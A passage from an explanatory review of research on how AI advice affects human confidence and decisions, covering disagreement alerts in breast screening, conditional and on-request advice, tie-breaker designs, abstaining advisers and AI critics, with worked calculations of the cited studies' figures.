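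The AI gave the verdict "under 21" for 70% of the people who were under 21 and 17.5% of those who were over 21. That verdict was four times as likely for a younger person, so it should divide the odds of "over 21" by four. By the same reasoning, the verdict "over 21" should divide the odds of "under 21" by 2.75. The table applies these figures to people whom the AI contradicted:

| First view | Confidence before | Average confidence after | Confidence under the odds rule |
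|---|---|---|---|
| Almost sure of "over 21" | 97.6% | 77.6% | 91% |
| Almost sure of "under 21" | 97.5% | 68.2% | 93% |
| Leaning towards "over 21" | about 55% | about 47% | 23% |
| Leaning towards "under 21" | about 55% | about 47% | 31% |

People who were almost sure lost three to seven times as much confidence as the odds rule allows, while people with only a slight leaning lost far too little. The pattern was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, and telling half the participants how accurate the AI was hardly changed it.

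The large losses look like erosion only if people's initial confidence was justified, and for most people it probably was not. The median participant's first answers had a mean squared error of 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" for every face. If the answers that people were almost sure of were right 75% of the time, the odds rule would give those answers a 43% chance of being right after the AI's verdict of "under 21", and an average of 77.6% would still be much too high.

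The researchers also explain why no single benchmark is correct here. The odds rule assumes that, among people of the same true age group, the AI's verdict doesn't depend on what the participant saw in the photograph. But a face that misleads a person may mislead the AI too. To calculate the right answer, participants would have needed to know how often the AI errs on faces that look to them like the one in the photograph, and they weren't told. The results therefore show that confidence fell too far given the confidence people stated, without showing that it fell too far given the confidence they should have had.

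In the self-diagnosis study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, by contrast, average confidence hardly fell after contradiction.

### Less sure after rejecting the advice

People also became less confident in their predictions about another person's generosity after receiving conflicting advice. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. The study was published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Each participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. The participant then predicted how much the other player had given in return, rated their confidence in the prediction, and saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI. Afterwards, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence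 again.

Confidence fell after people received the advice, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. Warranted doubt would produce the same difference, so this result doesn't show that rejecting an AI's advice is especially unsettling. People who keep their first answer have reason to be less sure of it because an adviser disputes it, whereas those who move towards the AI's estimate end up with an answer that has some support from both their own judgment and the AI's. People also chose whether to accept the advice, so those who rejected it may have differed in other ways.

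The researchers made up the AI's estimate by setting it above or below whatever the participant had predicted. It therefore contradicted good predictions as well as bad ones, and the disagreement carried no information about who was wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this, so their doubt may have been a sensible response to what they believed was an independent estimate.

Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment also had no group without advice, which it needed to measure the effect of conflict. Confidence might have fallen a little just because people had longer to think about an uncertain prediction. But rating an answer twice does not always lower confidence. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), confidence rose when a panel of AI advisers was unanimous and fell slightly when the panel was split, in one task from 3.47 to 3.26. Conflict is therefore a plausible cause of the fall in Soleimanof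 and Neufeld's experiment.

The researchers also found that, among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. So doubt can help people decide when to listen, provided that they doubt their correct answers less than their wrong ones. But Salvador does not report whether the advice lowered confidence more in bad predictions than in good ones, so it is unclear whether the advice made people usefully doubtful or just wore down their confidence.

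### Doubting right and wrong answers alike

People may lose confidence before an AI has disagreed with them. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner’s identity can tell* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 adults compared two patches of moving dots and decided which was moving closer to the vertical. They said whether they were sure, saw a partner's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Each completed 576 trials, half with a supposed human partner and half with a supposed machine. Both partners were scripts with the same accuracy.

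Participants were sure of their first answer in 59% of trials with the machine and 63% with the human. The accuracy of their first answers did not detectably differ, and confidence was lower with the machine for both right and wrong answers, which is consistent with a loss of confidence unrelated to being wrong. However, participants rated their confidence before they saw the partner's answer, so the difference was not a reaction to disagreement on that trial. The difference was also small, and the sample was very small. Since there were no trials without a partner, the human may have made participants surer, rather than the machine making them less sure.

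In an interview reported in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025), Sanchez speculates that participants assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their own confidence so that they would rely on it more. If so, they confused whether to switch answers with how likely their first answer was to be right. Having a better partner is a good reason to switch after a disagreement, but it doesn't make a person's first answer any less likely to be right.

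When the partner disagreed, participants switched answers 54% of the time with the machine and 35% with the human. Their final answers were right 87% of the time with the machine and 82% with the human. The extra switching helped because both partners were more accurate than the participants.

When people were unsure of an answer and the partner disagreed, they gave it up 61% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. When they were sure, they gave up 15% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. Anything that makes people less sure in general will therefore make them abandon right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

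In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people rated their confidence after an AI had contradicted them. They were more confident when they correctly rejected wrong advice than when they made an error, whether by keeping a wrong answer or by accepting wrong advice. This suggests that their doubt was at least partly related to being wrong. But people who correctly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident than people who made errors. They doubted a correct final answer, although that answer was the AI's and not their own first judgment.

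The effect of wrong advice on confidence also varies between studies. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cites two studies in which wrong advice made users less confident in their decisions and one in which it did not. But in the puzzle and film experiments described earlier, access to an AI that was often or nearly always wrong made people more confident. Many of those participants may have seen the AI's answer before settling on their own, in which case it did not contradict them.

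### From one answer to one's own ability

Doubting an answer about one face or one patient is different from doubting one's ability to judge. Yang (2026) measured something closer to the second kind of doubt in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*. The four experiments involved 859 people with at least a year's experience teaching or coaching physical education, including some senior students. Participants judged a hypothetical situation at work, then saw an AI recommendation that either agreed or conflicted with their judgment. Yang gives the example of a system that flags a high risk of injury in a student the teacher considers safe.

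In the first experiment, trust in the AI was 1.06 standard deviations lower after conflict than after agreement, a large difference. In the second, self-efficacy was also lower after conflict. Self-efficacy here means people's belief that they could weigh conflicting information and reach a workable decision with the AI's help. In the third experiment, the difference in self-efficacy was smaller among people who had scored higher on a psychological resilience questionnaire at least two days earlier.

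The experiments compared conflict only with agreement, so they don't establish that contradiction damaged people's belief in themselves. Participants rated their self-efficacy only once, after seeing the advice, and no group went without advice. Agreement may therefore have raised self-efficacy, rather than conflict lowering it. This is a serious possibility because, in the self-diagnosis experiment, agreement raised confidence about ten times as much as contradiction lowered it.

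The fourth experiment tested whether giving a reason for the recommendation would reduce the effect of conflict. Compared with agreement, conflict lowered trust by 0.81 without a reason and by 0.18 with one. Yang warns against treating this as an improvement. The situations had no objectively right answer, so the reason may have preserved trust in good or bad advice. Lower self-efficacy is similarly hard to judge, since some of the doubt may have been warranted.

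### After the AI has gone

A loss of confidence would be most worrying if it outlasted the disagreement. Two experiments tested people again after removing the AI, and both found lasting changes in confidence, but disagreement does not seem to have caused the changes in either experiment.

In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged about 80%. Participants' own answers were right 64% of the time.

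People's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it. It stayed closer when they worked alone again, although the effect weakened. Among participants who learned the right answer after each question, confidence moved less towards the AI's, and the lasting change was not statistically significant.

For most people, alignment meant becoming more confident, even though they were already overconfident. In the groups that could revise their answers, about three in ten first answers differed from the AI's, so participants often faced disagreement, but they did not become less confident overall. Some of the increase may have come from practice, which can't be ruled out because no group answered all 120 questions without an AI.

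Only 25 participants were more confident than the AI and could have become less confident by moving towards it. All of them were overconfident while the AI was present, so a fall would have improved their calibration. The experiment therefore included nobody whose justified confidence could have been worn away by the pull towards the AI. That might happen to an expert who is right 95% of the time and works with a hesitant AI.

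*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a case where a lasting loss of confidence was useful. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw predictions from an AI that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells without feedback or AI.

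Each group saw the same AI's predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, calibration error (the average squared gap between stated probability and actual frequency) fell from 0.063 to 0.041. This corresponds to a drop in the typical gap from about 25 percentage points to 20. Calibration error hardly changed in the other groups.

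The researchers described the change with a model that relates what people said to how often they were right:

Log-odds of "blast" in fact = α × log-odds of "blast" as stated + β

Perfect calibration means α = 1 and β = 0. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so people were still overconfident at the end, but less than at first. If we ignore β, a stated probability of 90% corresponded to an actual frequency of about 65% at first and 77% at the end.

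These people became less extreme in general and did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. Their accuracy improved by about four percentage points, much as it did in the other groups. Becoming less extreme helped because they had been too extreme to begin with, but the same shift could harm someone whose confidence was already about right.

The comparison between groups also helps separate the effect of disagreement from that of the AI's stated confidence. The AI's classifications were equally accurate in all three groups. Participants were right about 70% of the time, so if their errors were independent of the AI's, it contradicted them on roughly a third of the cells. Yet people who saw only its "blast" or "non-blast" verdicts gave almost as many extreme answers afterwards as before. About 30 contradictions by a highly accurate AI did not detectably lower their confidence, though it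 would have been reasonable for them to become more modest about their judgment. But they had already received feedback on 100 cells, so they may have learned little about their own ability from the contradictions.

So people's confidence can change in a lasting way after they work with an AI, at least within a single session. It is still only an inference that disagreement causes a lasting drop. A test would randomly assign people to work with an AI that often contradicts them, one that rarely does, or none at all, and then ask them to judge cases with known answers on their own. Whether their skill declines is a separate question, since people can lose confidence without becoming worse judges.

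### Training confidence before the advice arrives

If people knew how reliable their own judgment was, they could better decide how seriously to take a contradiction. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of teaching this: asking people to consider the opposite answer, asking them to treat a decision as a bet, and telling them whether they had been over- or underconfident. Considering the opposite and getting feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but people found considering the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

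In another study, calibration training reduced under-reliance on an AI and improved performance, but did not reduce over-reliance. We would expect this if the training mainly lowered overconfidence, which would make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was right.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, had less success with feedback. In their first study, 128 people made 20 income predictions and learned whether each was right and whether their confidence was suitable. Of these people, 90.6% were overconfident and 0.8% were underconfident. If that is typical, most people who lose some confidence after a disagreement will move closer to the level their accuracy justifies.

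In the second study, 159 people received similar feedback and then made 20 more predictions. Among those who continued without AI, neither accuracy nor calibration improved. Both improved among people who answered first and then saw the AI's advice, but Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive alignment with the AI. They say these participants adopted its predictions and level of confidence instead of assessing its advice critically. Someone who does this will be well calibrated as long as the AI is, but will not get any better at judging when it is wrong.

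Even training that corrects a judge's confidence may not make his decisions more accurate. The imaginary judge Omar is 90% sure of 50 of his answers and gets 40 of them right. If training taught him to say 80% instead, he would be perfectly calibrated. But if an AI that is also right 80% of the time contradicted one of those answers, he would be exactly 50% sure of it and have no reason to prefer either answer. He would still get 80 of his 100 cases right, whether he kept the contradicted answers or switched to the AI's. To do better, he would have to learn which of the 50 to doubt.

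## Should AI advice come first, on request, or only on disagreement?

It is hard to train people to notice which of their answers to doubt, but easier to change when they see the AI's advice. A system can show its answer alongside the case, wait until the person asks for it, or show it only when the person has answered differently.

### Anchoring and cognitive forcing

The usual argument for delaying advice is that it avoids anchoring, the tendency of a first reference point to pull later judgments towards it. Someone who sees the AI's verdict of "mismatch" beside two photographs of faces may start by looking for differences. If they answer first, the AI's verdict can't shape that answer. But their own answer can become the anchor, and they may defend it against good advice.

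Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can see or accept advice, such as by requiring them to answer first or ask for help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using choices about nutrition. The steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's explanations immediately. However, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* points out that the 2021 paper pooled the results for explanations on request with those for the other designs, so it is unclear whether making people ask would work by itself.

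### Advice on request

The three face-matching experiments tested this with a real face-recognition model. Participants in Germany decided whether the two face photographs in each pair showed the same man. The model judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

In the first experiment, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of face photographs. The AI's verdict appeared with the photographs for half the pairs, and participants had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key for 26.5% of those pairs. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with no money at stake consulted the AI on most of the questions. The people matching faces probably consulted it less because they had the evidence in front of them.

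Making people ask for the model's verdict did not detectably change their overall accuracy. Those who asked followed the verdict more readily than those who saw it automatically, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When people didn't ask, they avoided the model's errors but also missed its correct answers, which outnumbered the errors by about twelve to one.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but, for half the pairs, had to ask for a score showing how similar the model found the two faces. They asked for it on 12.0% of the pairs with a correct verdict and 19.9% of those with a wrong one, so they had some sense of when the AI was wrong. But they followed the AI less after asking, even when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve. The score added little information because the verdict was based on it: the model called any pair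 above 60% a match.

Advice on request also depends on people noticing that they need help. Someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask for advice.

### Advice only on disagreement

Conditional advice avoids this problem because the system compares the two answers itself. In the third experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict shown at once, and 40 with conditional advice. In the conditional part, they answered first, saw the verdict only if it differed from theirs, and then answered again. The researchers told them that a disagreement didn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

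People switched their answer in 43.6% of disagreements, and 93.2% of their final answers were right. When the advice was shown at once, about 92.3% were right, a difference that could be due to chance. People did better under both arrangements than they did working alone.

The paper reports that over-reliance fell from 2.12% of decisions with advice shown at once to 0.90% with conditional advice. To see what those percentages leave out, we can follow 1,000 decisions through the conditional procedure:

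1. The AI is right in 925 cases and wrong in 75.
2. When the AI is right, the person's first answer matches it in 827 cases and differs in 98. After seeing the advice, people correct 58 of those 98 errors and keep the other 40.
3. When the AI is wrong, the person's first answer is right in 56 cases. People keep 47 of those answers and give up 9.
4. In the remaining 19 cases, the person and the AI have made the same mistake. No advice appears, and the wrong answer stands.

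That leaves 827 + 58 + 47 = 932 right answers and 68 errors. The table compares these with the errors people made when they saw the advice right away.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice they had seen | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake and saw no advice | none | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

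The fall in over-reliance from 21 errors to 9 compares two different measures, because only the 21 includes shared errors. With its 19 shared errors counted, conditional advice produced 28 errors, more than the 21 with advice shown at once.

People had already made 19 of those 28 errors before they saw any advice. If people would also have made about 19 errors unaided in the other arrangement, showing the AI's wrong verdicts at once added only about two errors, while showing them after a first answer added nine. Accuracy on these cases was significantly lower with conditional advice, but the comparison is based on only nine face pairs that the model got wrong.

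Across all the pairs, final answers matched the AI's about 91% of the time with conditional advice and 89% with advice shown at once, so the disagreement alerts brought people slightly closer to the AI overall. This reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The researchers conclude that people followed the AI less when its advice was conditional, but this is true only of the advice people saw, all of which contradicted them.

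People handled the disagreements fairly well. They switched 59% of the time when the AI was right and 16% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. The people who predicted which students would drop out had a d′ of about 0.4.

Participants would still have made the 19 shared errors even if they had resolved every disagreement correctly. They knew that advice appeared only on disagreement, so they could take its absence as a sign that the AI agreed. In those 19 cases, the AI's agreement would have seemed to confirm a wrong answer. The researchers measured confidence only after disagreements, so it is unknown whether the absence of advice made people surer of those mistakes.

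### A disagreement alert in breast screening

Radiologists in Germany have used a disagreement alert in routine breast screening. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered about 462,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently, and each could choose to use software with AI support.

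The software included a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scans without seeing whether the AI considered them highly suspicious. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI did, an alert marked the region and asked the radiologist to reconsider. In the group of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software, the numbers were:

| Step | Screenings |
|---|---|
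| AI rated the scans highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| The woman had to return for more tests | 541 |
| The tests led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of screenings. Radiologists accepted 48% of them, and about one alert in eleven preceded a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in this group. Some might have been found without the alert, because the other radiologist may also have marked the scans. The counts also don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts concerned real cancers.

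After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that with AI support radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The share of women recalled for more tests was no higher with AI support. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

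The alert was also only part of the software. A second feature gave advice first, labelling 59% of scans "normal" before the radiologist looked at them. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with this label, 30 seconds on one with no label, and 99 seconds on one that the safety net had selected.

Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans labelled normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where nobody saw the AI's results, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans it had classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, radiologists with AI support would have found about 36 instead of 20. The label may have led them to miss some, though the numbers are small and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the roughly 260 additional detections implied by the overall estimate.

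### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

When an alert appears, the person who must settle the disagreement is also a party to it. *Beyond AI advice* tests an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't.

Suppose both people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all their errors are independent. Then:

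Expected accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the AI is wrong but both people are right, and where the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 82.6%. Two people with Ruth's accuracy would therefore do better in this arrangement than Ruth did with advice (75%) or the AI did alone (80%). Omar, who was good at telling right advice from wrong, reached 85% without a tie-breaker.

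The researchers tested the method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments of items such as skin lesions, news headlines and deepfake videos. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without it. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

Using a tie-breaker succeeded because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than people did when it had just contradicted them. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, tie-breakers chose the AI's answer 71% of the time, while people who received the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who received advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

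Compared with giving advice, the tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

The tree had the advantage of a second person's judgment in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, whereas the people receiving advice worked alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra opinion rather than from keeping the judgments independent. The tie-breakers also didn't know there was a disagreement to settle. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might judge the case differently.

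The tree also depends on a good tie-breaker. When the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third of participants, results were one to three points worse than with AI advice. In a task on fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, the tree also did worse than three versions of AI advice with explanations. A hospital could have junior doctors judge first and reserve its best diagnosticians for cases where the junior doctor and the AI disagree. As with an alert, though, nobody would look again at cases in which the first doctor and the AI made the same mistake.

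Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied a related arrangement with 15,356 women at a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's assessment. If either radiologist or the AI rated a case suspicious, it went to a conference of radiologists. The unit found 115 cancers, including 10 that only the AI had flagged and 13 that the AI had missed.

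Finding those 10 additional cancers meant more cases for the conference, up from 1,403 to 2,264. The number of women recalled for more tests also rose, from 689 to 838, or about 15 more recalls for each additional cancer. These figures don't include cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed.

### Hints instead of answers

An AI can also point out that a decision needs care without revealing its answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such hints with direct recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles. Players had some games in which the AI showed them the best move at critical moments, some in which it told them only that the moment was important, and some without help.

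Recommendations improved the current move more than hints did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Hints led players to slow down and think, and their later moves were also stronger. Both kinds of help were better than none. For expert players, hints gave more than 70% of the benefit of recommendations, while weaker players gained less from hints.

Poulidis and colleagues think that recommendations disrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. Or players may have followed a recommended move into a position whose purpose they didn't understand. That would matter more for plans with many steps than for separate cases, such as a series of scans. The chess AI was also extremely accurate. If a less reliable system gave hints at the wrong moments, people would waste effort on easy decisions and might relax during hard ones.

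Since the best amount of help depends on the person and the case, some researchers have built systems that choose it each time. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes one such system by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, published in 2026. Based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking, and how confident the AI is, the system gives a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation, or withholds its answer. It learned this policy through reinforcement learning, which means trying different actions and learning from their results.

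The researchers tested it in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, who chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. People whose system was trained for accurate decisions did better than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases they also did better than either people or the AI alone. The researchers trained other versions to help people learn, because the help that leads to the best immediate decision may not teach people the most.

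Forced delays can also be adjusted to the user's level of trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), such pauses reduced over-reliance among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Such a system needs a good estimate of trust, or it will slow people down when they have good reason to follow the advice.

### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

Advice can also cost more than it is worth. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose advisers that speak only when they expect to improve the result by enough to justify the effort of considering the advice. For a disagreement on a yes-or-no question, the logic in simplified form is:

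Expected value of advice = chance of acceptance × (chance the AI is right − chance the person is right) − cost of considering it

Suppose the AI is 75% likely to be right and the person accepts its advice half the time. The advice then adds an average of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25 right answers per decision, before subtracting any burden it imposes. If the AI is only 55% likely to be right, the gain falls to 0.05, and giving no advice may be better. This calculation assumes that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The researchers' own method estimates how each person responds to different levels of confidence, and chooses advice partly based on how likely that person is to accept it.

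In simulations based on real data, the method added more value than advisers that always gave advice. But these simulations can't show how people will interpret an adviser's silence.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied that question with 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help. In fact, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions and showed only the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, people in both groups received good advice that differed from their own answer.

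Among the 115 people who rated their financial expertise highest, 53.3% accepted this advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the rest, 68.1% accepted it if the AI had sometimes been silent and 73.4% if it had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts did not report more confidence in the AI's recommendations after it had been silent, so there is no sign that they took its silence as evidence of careful judgment.

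The researchers explain this gap by suggesting that constant advice tires people who trust their own judgment. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, 2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale. But in the statistical analysis, this reduced effort accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point gap remains unexplained.

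One possible cause is that self-rated experts in the other group grew tired of needless corrections. On those two decisions, instead of staying silent, their AI always recommended a different option, even when the person had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but a group of this size gives only a weak test. The experiment included only sound advice, so it can't show whether silence would also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

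Withholding AI advice can affect the current decision as well as later ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians first judged three cases alone. In later cases, an AI gave a score for each disease, but for some clinicians it withheld scores likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to them.

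The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so their filter was much better than a real one could be. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. The table shows how clinicians did on the diseases for which the AI's score was likely to mislead:

| | Without AI | Misleading score shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
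| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the misleading scores brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the scores. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases with visible scores. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

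People can also fail to realise that an AI has chosen to stay silent. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) tested SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to join in. Some of the 16 participants thought at first that it was slow or was waiting for a question. Participants could then open a record of the moments when it had chosen not to speak, and all 16 said this helped them understand how it decided when to intervene. Clinicians might also find it easier to ignore a missing score if the system explained why it withheld the score, but the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

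## Do AI critics and devil's advocates improve deliberation?

An AI critic responds to a person's reasoning or argues against their conclusion, whereas an ordinary AI adviser states an answer and perhaps explains it. The aim is to make people re-examine their reasons, which they do not reliably do when an AI simply gives a different answer.

### Four ways to challenge a decision

Suppose someone predicts that a house will sell for a high price because it is large and in good condition. An AI could challenge this prediction in several ways:

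- It can hold a contrary view. For example, it predicts a medium price and explains why.
- It can oppose by assignment. A devil's advocate argues for a lower price whatever the house is like, and would have argued for a higher one if the person had said "low".
- It can ask questions, such as what the person is assuming about the neighbourhood, without suggesting a price.
- It can check the person's argument for flaws, for example by pointing out that they ignored the number of bedrooms.

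Under the odds rule, people should become less sure of an answer when an AI that is usually right disagrees with it. But a devil's advocate contradicts right and wrong answers alike, so someone who was 70% sure should stay 70% sure until they have considered its arguments. Those arguments can help only if arguments for true answers tend to be more convincing than arguments for false ones.

Long before AI could play the part, management researchers recommended appointing a devil's advocate to stop teams from agreeing too easily. But as Han and Martelaro (2026) point out in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, people struggle to argue for views they don't hold, so their objections can be superficial. Their colleagues may also come to dislike them. If an AI plays the part, at least no team member risks being disliked for it. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues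 gave teams making risk predictions a devil's advocate based on a language model. According to Han and Martelaro, it led teams to examine the information more carefully and, under some conditions, improved their decisions.

Also in 2024, Ma and colleagues proposed "human-AI deliberation", in which a person and an AI each state their predictions and reasons, then discuss where they differ. The AI argues for its own view. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) object in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* that this approach shows people how their argument differs from the AI's but leaves them to find the flaws in their own.

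### Checking a person's reasons

Tian and colleagues built a system to look for those flaws. They call the method AI-Assisted Critical Thinking (AACT) and tested it on house prices. It needs a model trained on the same kind of decision, in this case one that estimates the probability that a house sold for a low, medium or high price. The process has six steps:

1. The person predicts a price band, selects the features of the house that support the prediction, and states their confidence.
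2. The model calculates how confident it would be in the person's prediction if it knew only those features. It does this by averaging over possible values of the others.
3. It repeats the calculation with one feature added or removed. If its confidence changes by more than four percentage points, it may have found a flaw. It also looks for the strongest set of features in favour of a different price.
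4. The system asks the person how the same change would affect their own confidence.
5. Only then does it show how much the model's confidence changed, along with the corresponding change in the share of matching houses in the training data that sold in that price band.
6. The person can revise their prediction, reasons and confidence.

The calculation in step 3 is counterfactual, because it asks what would follow from a different argument about the same house:

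Effect of adding a feature = model's confidence with the feature − model's confidence without it

In the paper's example, someone is 76% sure that a house has a high price because of its living area and overall condition. Given only those two features, the model's confidence is 67%. Adding the fact that the house has three bedrooms raises it to 78%, so the person has overlooked a supporting reason worth 11 points. A feature that lowered the model's confidence by more than four points would be an overlooked objection. If removing one of the person's chosen features raised the model's confidence, that feature would be an unreliable reason.

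In the experiment, the system first told people which of their reasons matched the model's. It then pointed out features they had overlooked, identified which of their reasons were unreliable, and made the case for a different price. It skipped any stage where it found nothing to report. It never showed the model's prediction.

The 402 participants each judged 20 houses described by eight features. One group worked alone throughout. The others had AI help with ten of the houses, in the form of a recommendation with an explanation, evidence for and against each price band, or AACT. The AI's prediction, whether shown or hidden, was right for eight of those ten houses. Over-reliance here has the broad meaning, which includes shared errors.

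| Measure | AI recommendation | AACT |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers matching the AI's prediction | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Switching rate | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Over-reliance | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Under-reliance | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

Tian and colleagues describe AACT as highly effective at reducing over-reliance. But the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the rise in under-reliance affected more houses. Per 100 houses, people with AACT followed about three fewer wrong predictions and rejected about six more right ones. The rates in the table imply that they got 58–67% of the houses right, compared with 64–70% for people who saw recommendations. The ranges are wide because someone who avoids the AI's wrong price can still choose the other wrong one. This difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups given recommendations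 or given evidence for each price were clearly more accurate than people working alone, and the AACT group was not.

If the rates in the table stayed the same, AACT could improve on recommendations only if the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. Even that threshold assumes everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price.

Some of the fall in over-reliance is unsurprising, since people can't copy a prediction they can't see. But people who saw evidence for and against each price didn't see the prediction either, and they switched to it in 39.3% of disagreements. The order of AACT's stages may also have mattered. It began by confirming some of the person's reasons and often suggested more, which could make people more confident in a wrong answer before they saw the case for another price.

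People who used AACT were more likely than those working alone to report looking for evidence against their own view. But they became no better at judging houses without help, and 75 of the 102 who gave a valid answer would have preferred a direct recommendation. Some complained of too much information or said the system made them doubt their answers.

Over-reliance fell most among people who called themselves very familiar with AI. It also fell more among people who were familiar with the housing market and among those with a university degree. These groups may be better able to use detailed criticism, but the estimates are rough because each person saw only two wrong predictions.

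### The case for asking questions

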